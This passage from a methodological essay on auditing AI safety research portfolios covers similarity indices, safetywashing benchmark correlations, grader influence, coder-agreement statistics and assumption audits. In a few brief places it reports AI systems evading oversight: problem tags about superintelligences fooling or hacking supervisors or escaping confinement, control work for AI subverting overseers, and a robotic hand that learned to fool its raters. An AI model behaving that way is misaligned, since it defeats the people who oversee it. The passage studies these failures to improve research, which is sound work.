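| A. Human feedback | M1, M2 | Preference data, T | People | X |
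| B. AI feedback | M1, M2 | Preference data, T | M3 | X |
| C. Debate | M1, M3 | Exam questions | People | X |
| D. Interpretability | M2 | Web text | M3 | X |
| E. Evaluation | M1, M2, M3 | T, S | M3 | X |
| F. Agent theory | None | None | None | X |

A and B each have six items and share five, so their Jaccard index is 5/7 = 0.71. A and C share three items (M1, the human grader and the assistant), so their index is 3/8 = 0.38. Using the indices for all fifteen pairs as the similarity matrix gives an effective number of 2.0, compared with 1.7 from the earlier guesses. Debate accounts for much of the difference, because its guessed similarity to A was 0.8.

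The Jaccard index weights every item equally, which is hard to justify. An analyst looking for relabelled work should give common items less weight, as with widely cited references, but one worried about shared failure should focus on the common items. Teams can also apply different methods to the same materials. One team might retrain M2 while another traces its internal calculations, and their results may be easier to combine because they chose the same model.

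Spending can also be concentrated on a few models. If each agenda's money is divided equally among the models it studies, M1, M2 and M3 receive 38, 51 and 11 per cent of the money spent on studying models, and the effective number of models is 2.4. For datasets, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, 2021) found that researchers on a given machine-learning task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, many from a few elite institutions.

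If several agendas rely on the same flawed benchmark, their results can be wrong in the same way. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a model could get a headline score of 0.69 by answering "unsafe" to every record. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

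The answer also depends on which column an analyst compares. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight safety benchmarks, none of which was among the four that Wang and colleagues audited, so the Jaccard index for safety benchmarks is 0. But the model families it names come from ten developers, including seven of the nine in the audit, so the Jaccard index for developers is about 7/12, or 0.58.

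### Whether differently named benchmarks measure different things

A list of the materials each agenda uses can repeat the jangle fallacy, because it counts two benchmarks with different names as different even if they measure the same thing. Running the same set of models on both benchmarks tests for this. If both rank the models in the same order, the second benchmark adds little information.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this test on many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They first took the scores of several dozen models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that varies most across models, and used this sum as each model's capability score. For the 26 models trained as chat assistants, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores.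 Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which compares how the two rank the models and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Benchmark | Supposed subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with people's preferences | 0.79 |
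| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to agree with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, about half of the safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from tests of ability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety, and say that some areas of safety may be a jangle, or another name, for capabilities.

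Their example of calibration explains how a choice of formula can cause this. A calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, and it breaks down into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

A model can be better calibrated than another and still have a worse Brier score. Suppose one model always assigns 80 per cent confidence to its answers and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10 (lower is better). Another always assigns 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Among chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure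 of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

### Objections to the correlation test

A high correlation across existing models doesn't establish that two benchmarks measure one property. Developers may give their most capable models the most safety training, which would make both scores rise together for different reasons. The correlation also doesn't show that improving one score requires improving the other. Researchers would have to test that by applying a safety technique to a fixed model. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can make comparisons on a fixed model, but argue that such conventions erode once a benchmark becomes popular.

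Their conclusion about scalable oversight goes too far. They show that QuALITY and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, mostly measure ability, and infer that many oversight methods are repackaged attempts to raise it. But oversight researchers can use such questions to test whether debate makes a weak judge more accurate, by comparing the judge's accuracy with and without it. The overall correlation with capability doesn't measure this difference, so it wouldn't justify merging debate with ordinary capability research.

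Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as safe from safetywashing because making a model more capable lowers its score. But for someone counting independent measurements, a correlation of −0.88 with general ability makes WMDP as redundant as a correlation of 0.88 would, since reversing a ranking of models by general ability would predict their WMDP ranking quite well. The test also can't be applied to agendas that have no established benchmarks. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research for this reason, and proofs about idealised agents don't produce scores for models either.

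Small samples of models can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues at first found a trade-off between avoiding false alarms on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Models from the same developer are also not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models.

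### Later tests, and the influence of the grader

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. If the concepts are sound, benchmarks in the same group should rank models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups.

Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems. Among the rest, safety benchmarks in the same group often failed to correlate with each other. Correlations within the groups for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were frequently near zero or negative, which looks like jingle. Most ability benchmarks failed to correlate more strongly within their group than across groups. Tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge" agreed about as well across the two groups as within them, which looks like jangle. Desai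 and colleagues caution that a weak correlation may only mean that a concept such as bias has several real dimensions. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could account for much of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge.

In a regression by Desai and colleagues, sharing a format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept did. When they defined format only as whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient was 0.53 for format and −0.06 for concept. One refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks that a language model graded.

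This casts some doubt on a result from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They used factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many scores by a few hidden factors. If two benchmarks each have a weight of 0.9 on the same factor and share nothing else, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Across 134 models, three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent of the variation in scores on the eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 per cent.

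| Factor | Benchmarks | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text-comparison score; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The factors' names suggest that they reflect subject matter, but they divide the benchmarks equally well by type of grader. AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet AdvBench falls into a different factor, with the only other benchmark that uses phrase matching. Eight benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations. Doing so would require regrading the same answers with a different grader and checking whether the same factors appear.

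Either way, the eight benchmarks don't provide eight independent measurements. Groups of four, two and two have an effective number of 2.7. Even that may be too high, because one standard method for choosing the number of factors retained only two.

### One model in several roles

A grader's influence matters more when separate teams use the same few models for grading. In the study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded every model's performance on AgentHarm and was also one of the 18 models tested. It gave itself the third-lowest safety score, so its grading shows no obvious bias in its own favour. But if it tends to overlook some kind of harmful action, every model that takes such actions will look safer than it is, both in this study and in any other that uses the same grader.

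A list that separates subjects from graders can miss this. In the invented portfolio, debate researchers study M3, while interpretability researchers use it as a grader. If these roles are listed separately, the assistant is the only item the two agendas share, and their Jaccard index is 0.13. If M3 counts as one item whatever its role, the index is 0.29. A weakness in M3 could affect both agendas. Debate researchers might mistake a quirk of M3 for a general fact about debate, and interpretability researchers might accept wrong explanations of what a network is doing.

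A shared AI research assistant can connect even agendas that study no language model. Without the assistant column, the invented portfolio has an effective number of 2.3, and formal agent theory has nothing in common with the rest. Adding one assistant that everybody uses lowers the number to 2.0. This drop probably overstates the assistant's effect if it only corrects grammar, and understates it if it picks the hypotheses and writes the analysis. If a single AI system carried out all the research for several agendas, differences between their stated methods would offer little protection against a mistake the system makes repeatedly.

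Recent papers show why the record has to include what an AI tool was used for, as well as which tool it was. Desai and colleagues report using Claude and ChatGPT to edit prose, fill in parts of tables, and write code for processing data and drawing charts. Shrestha and colleagues report using AI only to make their writing clearer and more fluent. Errors in data-processing code, or in a language model's first sorting of papers for the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, matter more than awkward sentences because they could change a finding.

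Researchers can test for this dependence by repeating a sample of studies with one role changed at a time, for instance by using a different grader with the same models and questions. If the conclusion changes, it depended on the grader. If it doesn't, that is reassuring only to the extent that the two graders make different mistakes.

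## Auditing assumptions that agendas share

An assumption audit is a direct search for premises that agendas share, including unwritten ones that a comparison of their citations, texts and materials would miss. Auditors take one assumption at a time and decide whether each agenda's work would lose its value if that assumption were false. The portfolio's exposure to an assumption is the share of its money, people or papers that goes to agendas depending on it.

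### Earlier proposals

Planners at RAND, an American research organisation, devised assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. They search a plan for assumptions that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change if they were false, and vulnerable, meaning that events could plausibly make them false during the plan's lifetime. They then choose signposts that would warn that an assumption is failing, actions that might keep it true, and hedges in case it fails. RAND's planners examine one plan at a time, whereas auditing a research field means asking the same questions about many plans and adding up the answers.

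People working on alignment have made similar proposals. One argued that the field needs to audit its assumptions more than ordinary sciences do. Physicists needn't examine every premise of a theory whose predictions come true, but nobody can yet test an alignment method on the future systems that matter most, so researchers have to check its premises separately. Another compared four approaches to inner alignment, getting a trained model to pursue the objective its developers intended. The comparison used two questions: how precise a theory of rational agency can be, and whether a system that behaves like an agent must have the internal structure of one. The resulting table was small, but one cell had two answers and another had none, and its author doubted that one of the questions was well posed.

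A third proposal was for a survey that would describe every agenda by the assumptions behind it. A researcher who liked the idea warned that it would take a lot of time. He had assessed other people's agendas about three times, and each assessment took him roughly 100 hours. The Shallow Review spent about two hours on each agenda. At 100 hours per agenda, two people who each coded all 70 agendas would need 14,000 hours between them, or about eight working years. An audit with a few narrow questions should take much less time, though it will miss more.

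### The procedure

1. List candidate assumptions.
2. Write a coding question for each, with rules for borderline cases.
3. Have two people code every agenda independently and give a short reason for each code.
4. Report how well they agree, then settle the disagreements.
5. Put the final codes in a table, with a row for each agenda and a column for each assumption.
6. For each column, add up the shares of the agendas that depend on the assumption.

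The Shallow Review supplies candidates for the list, because many of its entries include a theory of change, an account of how the work is supposed to reduce the danger. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists a dozen assumptions behind steering a model as it runs, including that language models might scale to human-level AI, that training doesn't produce an inner optimiser with goals of its own, that a model can't easily deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists the same dozen, word for word, though it covers a quite different technique, in which developers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't become more inclined to misbehave in general.

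Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) probably lists the same assumptions for both agendas as an editing convenience. In the long version of the survey, the list applies to iterative alignment as a whole, the heading that covers both agendas. Activation engineering, whose method overlaps with steering, comes under another heading and has a different, shorter rationale. Coders have to judge each agenda separately, because copying assumptions from the headings would hide the differences between the first two agendas and make activation engineering and steering look less alike than they are.

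An audit question works better when it describes a specific way for the assumption to fail: "Suppose the most dangerous AI systems turn out not to be large pretrained language models. Would this agenda's main results still help to make them safe?" A question like "Does this agenda assume that language models are important?" is likely to get a vague yes.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out rules for coding alignment papers, and an auditor could borrow most of them. Coders use only the paper, its appendices and the material it links to. They infer nothing from the researchers' reputation, choose the lower score when the evidence is unclear, and write a short justification for every score. Choosing the lower score suits Navaie's purpose, which is to check whether papers follow good practices, but it would not work for an assumption audit. Researchers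 seldom state what they take for granted, so coders who counted only explicit assumptions would find hardly any exposure. They have to infer from the method which assumptions the work depends on, and show their reasoning so that the researchers can dispute it.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Percentage agreement is the share of agendas to which both coders give the same code. It takes no account of luck. Cohen's kappa does:

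kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own proportions of yes and no but assigned the answers at random. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from both coders' pooled answers would differ. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing codes. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that it can also treat some disagreements as larger than others, which helps when the codes form a scale. Alpha is read the same way as kappa, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance.

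Suppose two people code 20 agendas on two yes-or-no questions. On each question, they agree about 18 agendas and disagree about 2, and each answers yes for one of those 2.

| | Nearly every agenda depends on the assumption | About half the agendas do |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 18 | 9 |
| Both coders say no | 0 | 9 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
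| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the middle column, each coder says yes to 19 of the 20 agendas. Two coders who said yes at random at that rate would agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of the time. The observed agreement of 90 per cent is slightly lower, so kappa is negative.

Coders can agree on nearly every case and still get a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that, with two equally accurate coders, the paradox tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than 60 per cent of cases. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of raters had 88 to 100 per cent agreement on schizoid personality disorder, but their kappas ranged from 0.57 to 1. An audit of widely shared assumptions will often run into the paradox, because almost all the answers in its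 most important columns will be yes.

The usual remedy is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends it for lopsided data, but cautions that the verbal labels used for kappa values don't apply to AC1. For an audit, though, the low kappa is useful because it reflects a problem that an AC1 of 0.89 would hide: the two coders agree that exposure is about 95 per cent, but they haven't agreed on a single agenda that escapes the assumption. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking each category's contribution separately, and the simplest way to do that here is to publish the counts of yeses, noes and disagreements.

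Low agreement can also point to a badly written question. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, coders agreed on whether the student had reported an effect size in 83 per cent of theses. Alpha was 0.66, just under the study's threshold of 0.667 for acceptable agreement. Most of the disagreement arose because the coders hadn't settled whether a correlation counted as an effect size.

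### Three degrees of dependence on language models

The language-model paradigm is the premise that the AI systems to be made safe are, or will resemble, large pretrained language models. Whether an agenda depends on it is rarely a plain yes or no, because researchers use language models in different ways:

- As a test bed. The researchers experiment on language models because these are available and capable, but the method would make sense for other systems.
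- As an instrument. The method needs a language model to do part of the work, such as reading written principles or describing a finding in words. The system to be made safe could be something else.
- By definition. The method applies only to language models, or to systems built very like them.

The table below applies this scale to eight real agendas. The codes are based on Arb Research's short summaries, so coders who read each agenda's own papers might well code some agendas differently.

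| Agenda | What the work involves, according to Arb Research | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Explaining what it means for an agent to be aligned, whatever it runs on | None |
| Brainlike-AGI safety | Working out how the brain produces social instincts, with a future kind of AI in mind | None |
| High-actuation spaces | Inferring a system's goals without relying on any one form of computation | None |
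| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Modelling strategic interaction between AI systems | Test bed |
| Debate | Exploiting a hoped-for advantage of arguing for true claims | Test bed |
| AI explanations of AIs | Building AI tools that describe what parts of a network respond to | Instrument |
| Introspection training | Training a language model to predict what interpretability tools would find | By definition |
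| Iterative alignment | Adjusting pretrained models by optimising their output | By definition |

The fourth row shows why a summary isn't enough. Nothing in the game theory requires a language model, but four of the twelve outputs that Arb Research lists for that agenda name language models in their titles. Debate has its own entry in the review as work for the worst case, but four debate papers also appear under "black-box make-AI-solve-it", an iterative-alignment entry whose stated assumptions include that deception is hard. Researchers can evidently use one method under quite different assumptions, so it may be better to code papers first and agendas afterwards.

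Exposure also depends on how the agendas are weighted. Arb Research gives headcounts for six of the eight agendas. Four of those six depend on language models to some degree, so exposure is 67 per cent if every agenda counts equally. Weighted by people, it is at least 97 per cent, because iterative alignment has more than 500 people and the two agendas with no dependence have at most 15 between them. The six agendas are illustrations, not a sample of the field, and the weighted figure depends heavily on whether the people in iterative alignment count as alignment researchers.

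### Exposure of the invented portfolio

In the invented portfolio, A (human feedback), C (debate) and E (behavioural evaluation) can reasonably count as using language models as a test bed. In the case of A, researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons years before anyone trained chatbots that way. B (AI feedback) uses a language model as an instrument, because it needs one to read the written principles and rate answers. D (interpretability of language models) depends on them by definition, while F (agent theory) doesn't depend on them.

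| What counts as dependence | Agendas | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of language models | A, B, C, D, E | 95% |
| Use as an instrument or by definition | B, D | 40% |
| By definition only | D | 20% |

A second coder might classify C and E differently. Debaters have to argue in ordinary language, so C arguably needs language models as an instrument. Most behavioural evaluations consist of written prompts, which would make E dependent by definition. On that coding, the middle figure rises from 40 to 65 per cent and the bottom one from 20 to 30. The two coders would agree completely about which agendas use language models at all, but they would agree on only four of the six about whether an agenda uses them as more than a test bed, with a kappa of 0.40. The 95 per cent figure is therefore the most reliable, but it is also the least informative because it doesn't separate agendas that need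 language models from those that use them for convenience.

The three rows also concern slightly different assumptions. B depends mainly on language models being good enough at judging. If another architecture became dominant, language models would still exist, and B's researchers could keep using them as judges. Only the bottom row comes close to measuring how much an agenda depends on the paradigm itself.

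On the other hand, calling something a test bed is a claim that the method will transfer to other kinds of system, and often nobody has tried to transfer it. A cautious auditor would accept the claim only if researchers have used the method on another kind of system or have given a specific argument that it would work there. F also assumes that real AI systems resemble the idealised decision-makers in its theorems, and the portfolio's exposure to that assumption is 5 per cent.

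### Whether the focus on language models is justified

High exposure can be reasonable. The most capable general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are language models with further training. Researchers can experiment on them now but can only speculate about a successor, and safer language models are worth having even if something else replaces them. Arb Research defends practical work on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown) on similar grounds, arguing that companies will probably build human-level AI with something like their current training pipelines.

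This argument is stronger the sooner such systems arrive. According to Arb Research, leaders of four large AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automated AI research or, in one case, superintelligence. If the earlier dates are right, a new kind of system would have little time to overtake language models. But company leaders have commercial reasons to sound confident, so their dates are weak evidence.

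Some researchers expect a different kind of system. Steve Byrnes, who works on brainlike-AGI safety, has in mind "a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning", in which one part would choose actions, another would judge how well things are going, and both would draw on a learned model of the world. The people working on high-actuation spaces are also preparing for the possibility of a different kind of system. Most AI researchers may also still be working on something other than language models. In Khanbayov and Kurban's conference count, about four in five papers from 2025 had no language-model keyword, though papers can involve language models without using the keywords. The count also doesn't show which of those papers, if any, will lead to a successor.

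Part of the disagreement comes from the word "resemble". Arb Research notes that the Chinese company ByteDance works on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one piece at a time. Behavioural tests would carry over to such a model fairly easily, but monitoring a model's written reasoning might not. An auditor could split the single assumption into three: that dangerous systems will be neural networks, that developers will pretrain them on text, and that they will reason in words people can read. Each would have its own set of agendas that depend on it. Someone could also be confident of the first assumption and doubt the third.

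The case for putting most of the effort into language models seems good, but the case for putting 95 per cent there is weaker. Someone who gives the paradigm an 80 per cent chance would be leaving 5 per cent of the effort for the other 20 per cent of the possibilities. That makes sense only if they think work on unknown architectures is currently much less productive, which is a reasonable view but still an assumption.

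### Problem tags as a partial audit of aims

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety already includes something like an audit of what agendas aim at. It tags agendas with the problems each would help with if it succeeded, chosen from 13 problems adapted from a 2023 list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
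| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| AI systems with different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| Accepting correction runs against an agent's incentives | 6 |
| Six other problems, together | 14 |

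The three most-tagged problems have 79 of the 128 tags, or 62 per cent. The squared shares add up to 0.151, so the effective number of target problems is 6.6. One problem has no tags, namely that a plan for averting catastrophe may be too complex for people to check.

The 6.6 is based on counting tags, so an agenda with five tags, such as guaranteed-safe AI (getting AI systems to produce outputs with formal guarantees), counts five times as much as an agenda with one, regardless of the effort behind each. Splitting each agenda's weight equally among its tags would correct this, and agendas could then be weighted by money or headcount. In its account of its methods, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety calls the tags its compilers' ["best guess"] and reports no agreement statistic. Dalrymple's list reflects one view of the field, so agendas with other motives may fit it badly.

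Agendas that address the same problem can use different methods. Agent foundations and data attribution are both tagged with the problem of goals that generalise wrongly, but agent foundations researchers develop philosophical and mathematical accounts of agency, while data attribution researchers measure how much individual training examples influence a model's behaviour. Agendas can also share a method without sharing a tag. Activation engineering and pragmatic interpretability both rely on steering but have no tag in common. A similarity matrix built from these tags would therefore rate the first pair as more similar than the second, although the first pair shares almost nothing except a goal.

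The compilers also guessed how hard a version of the alignment problem each agenda is designed for, which comes closer to auditing its assumptions. They put activation engineering in the average case and control in the worst case, in which the AI system actively tries to subvert its overseers. If the worst case is true, work designed for the average case will probably lose much of its value, whatever problem it targets.

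### A study of evidence practices

Coders can apply the same procedure to the evidence researchers offer. Navaie has registered a plan for such a study on the Open Science Framework, where researchers can file their methods before collecting data. Navaie plans to randomly sample at least 30 alignment papers from four subfields: training on human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness. (Red-teamers deliberately attack a system to find its faults.) Two people are to code each paper on five yes-or-no markers.

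So far, Navaie has reported only a pilot of ten papers and was the only coder. Four of the papers were on human feedback, three on red-teaming and evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

| Marker | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Discloses materials | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
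| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

All four papers that reported worst-case results were on red-teaming or robustness, where such tests are the subject of the research. None of the six papers on human feedback or interpretability reported any. The overall figure of 40 per cent therefore reflects how many papers of each type were in the pilot. The difference between subfields is more interesting, although it is based on very few papers.

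If confirmed, the absence of independent verification would matter more, because subfields with quite different methods would share this weakness. Navaie's conclusion that independent verification "cannot be common in alignment research" goes somewhat too far. Even if the ten papers are representative and Navaie coded them correctly, an upper limit of 28 per cent means that more than a quarter of papers could have been independently verified. The marker also misses replications that other teams carry out after a paper appears, because it counts only checks that the paper itself cites. A search for later replications would be a fairer test.

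Navaie's other exercise, an audit of eight influential papers on eight principles, shows how much the results depend on how strict the coder's criteria are. Nine of the ten pilot papers passed the uncertainty marker, which required only a substantive discussion of limitations. All eight audited papers scored 0 out of 2 on uncertainty accounting, where full marks required a structured register of assumptions and possible failures. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored "near zero across all groups audited", but the published averages are 0 for red-teaming, 0.75 for human feedback and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 means strong internal checks without independent ones, so the interpretability and robustness papers did include some verification.

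A second person scored three of the eight papers, giving 24 pairs of scores. Agreement was 83 per cent, and weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79. These figures are encouraging, but they pool all eight principles. Every paper scored 0 on two of the principles, and the averages for two others were exactly 1 in every group. Coders who had learned only the typical score for each principle would often agree, which would raise the pooled kappa. Calculating agreement separately for each principle would avoid this problem, but three papers are far too few.

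## Tracing dependence on human judgement

An assumption audit can also examine which agendas depend on people's judgement being right. This is harder to code than dependence on language models, because the judgement may enter several steps before the result. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". To check this for a particular method, an auditor can work backwards from the final standard of correctness, asking at each step who or what supplied the judgement and whether a mistake there would reach the result.

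### From the result back to the judge

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes an intermediate stage in training on human feedback. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, then adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

These steps don't correct mistakes that raters make consistently. Casper and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to appear to grasp the object by moving in front of it. The usual test would not catch this, because developers check a reward model by having people judge the outputs of the system trained on it, and the same illusion would fool them.

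Other methods have different immediate judges, but people's judgement usually enters somewhere.

| Method | Immediate judge | Where people's judgement enters | Mistake that would pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | The choice between the answers | A consistent bias in the choices |
| AI feedback under written principles | A language model | The principles, and the text and feedback from which the model learned | A bad principle, or a consistent misreading of a good one |
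| Debate | A person or a model | The verdict, or the verdicts used to train an AI judge | A false claim that judges find convincing |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model | The labels from which the weaker model learned | A consistent error that the stronger model learns to copy |
| Model grading | A language model | The grading instructions, and the answers used to test the grader | Wrong answers that the grader tends to accept |
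| Interpretability labels | A person or model that describes a pattern in the network | The description, or the labelled examples behind it | A correct measurement with the wrong meaning attached |
| Rewards checked by a program or proof | The program | The choice of what to check | A requirement that someone forgot to write down |

Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of answers. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that it still needs a dataset of preferences. Developers therefore avoid errors in the reward model, but any errors in the preferences remain.

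Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether AI feedback depends on human judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes its use in control tasks "without any human involvement". That is true of the individual ratings, but people wrote much of the text the rating model learned from, and they usually write the principles too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as building on a model's ability to approximate human judgements about what one ought to do.

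The judge in a debate can be an AI model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) mentions AI judges trained to predict human judgements, whose verdicts depend on people only indirectly. Replacing people with weaker AI models may make debate less effective at correcting a judge's mistakes, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. A judge's mistakes also matter more when developers use the verdicts as training rewards, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), because the trained model can learn to repeat whatever fooled the judge.

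In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, and researchers hope it will outperform the weaker model. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. Researchers can run the experiment on questions with known answers and score the stronger model against those answers. An auditor should ask where the answers came from, and what would replace them for questions that nobody can answer yet.

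Model graders can make one kind of error more often than another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges, and in about 60 to 65 per cent of their errors, the best three accepted a wrong answer. Training against such a grader would reward plausible mistakes. In mathematics, *SLMJury* could use a symbolic algebra program as the standard, and the program recognised some correct solutions in unusual notation that the judges rejected. A program or proof checker is much harder to fool than a rater, but it checks only whether an output meets the specification, so someone still has to decide whether the specification is right.

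Interpretability researchers measure a network's activity without relying on human judgement, but they need it to decide what a pattern means. Shi and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model's answers were correct. This required reference answers, which came from experts or curated answer keys. If a key had been consistently wrong, the probe would have learned the wrong distinction, even if the measurements of the model's activity were accurate.

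### Exposure under different coding rules

The invented portfolio's exposure to human judgement depends on how far back the auditor goes.

| What counts as dependence | Agendas | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the outputs | A, C | 45% |
| People also write the principles by which a model judges them | A, B, C | 65% |
| People also label the results of evaluations | A, B, C, E | 75% |
| People also decide what patterns inside a network mean | A, B, C, D, E | 95% |
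| People also decide whether a theory's axioms are sensible | All | 100% |

The difference between 65 and 75 per cent depends on how E's researchers run their evaluations. They need a human rating, or a model trained on such ratings, to decide whether an answer was manipulative, but not to establish whether a model copied a file without permission.

The last row is defensible too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people will ultimately have to test formal theories of reasoning against their own judgement. But a rule that counts every agenda as dependent can't help anyone choose between them. It would be more useful to ask the narrower question of whether an agenda's main results would still help if people consistently preferred persuasive false answers to true ones. The results of A and C would be seriously undermined. So would B's if its rating model had learned the same preference,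 but much of the work in D, E and F would still be useful.

### Ninety-four papers on value alignment

Smart and colleagues audited alignment papers to find out what researchers mean by human values. They started from four works with more than 1,000 citations each: a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, a 2021 paper on a general language assistant, and two 2022 papers on training language models with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these works and sorted them by citation count. After discarding papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they had 94.

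Two coders from a team of five read each paper and answered 13 questions. Each question offered two answers and a "not applicable" option. The published agreement statistics have 15 rows because they include two more items, on where values come from and whose values they are.

| Question | Main result | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers measure values? | 90% yes | 89% | 0.54 |
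| Are values revealed preferences or prescribed principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% | 0.47 |
| What are the sources for determining values? | No figure in the text | 58% | 0.41 |
| Is the approach abstract or concrete? | No figure in the text | 81% | 0.38 |
| Does the paper use utility maximisation? | 87% yes | 84% | 0.37 |
| Can values emerge in AI on their own? | No figure in the text | 69% | 0.35 |
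| Does the paper state which humans' values? | 91% no | 80% | 0.30 |
| Which humans' values? | No figure in the text | 87% | 0.30 |
| Is the account of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% | 0.24 |
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% no | 75% | 0.22 |
| Is there one basic value (monism) or several (pluralism)? | No figure in the text | 54% | 0.22 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51% | 0.13 |
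| Should AI follow human values? | No figure in the text | 57% | 0.09 |
| How many people rated the outputs? | 29 of 94 papers give a number | 64% | 0.06 |
| Do values belong to individuals or collectives? | Mostly individuals | 61% | 0.03 |

Utility maximisation means choosing the option whose outcome scores highest on a single numerical scale of goodness. A thin account of values treats them as something to calculate with, while a thick account describes their place in the life of a society.

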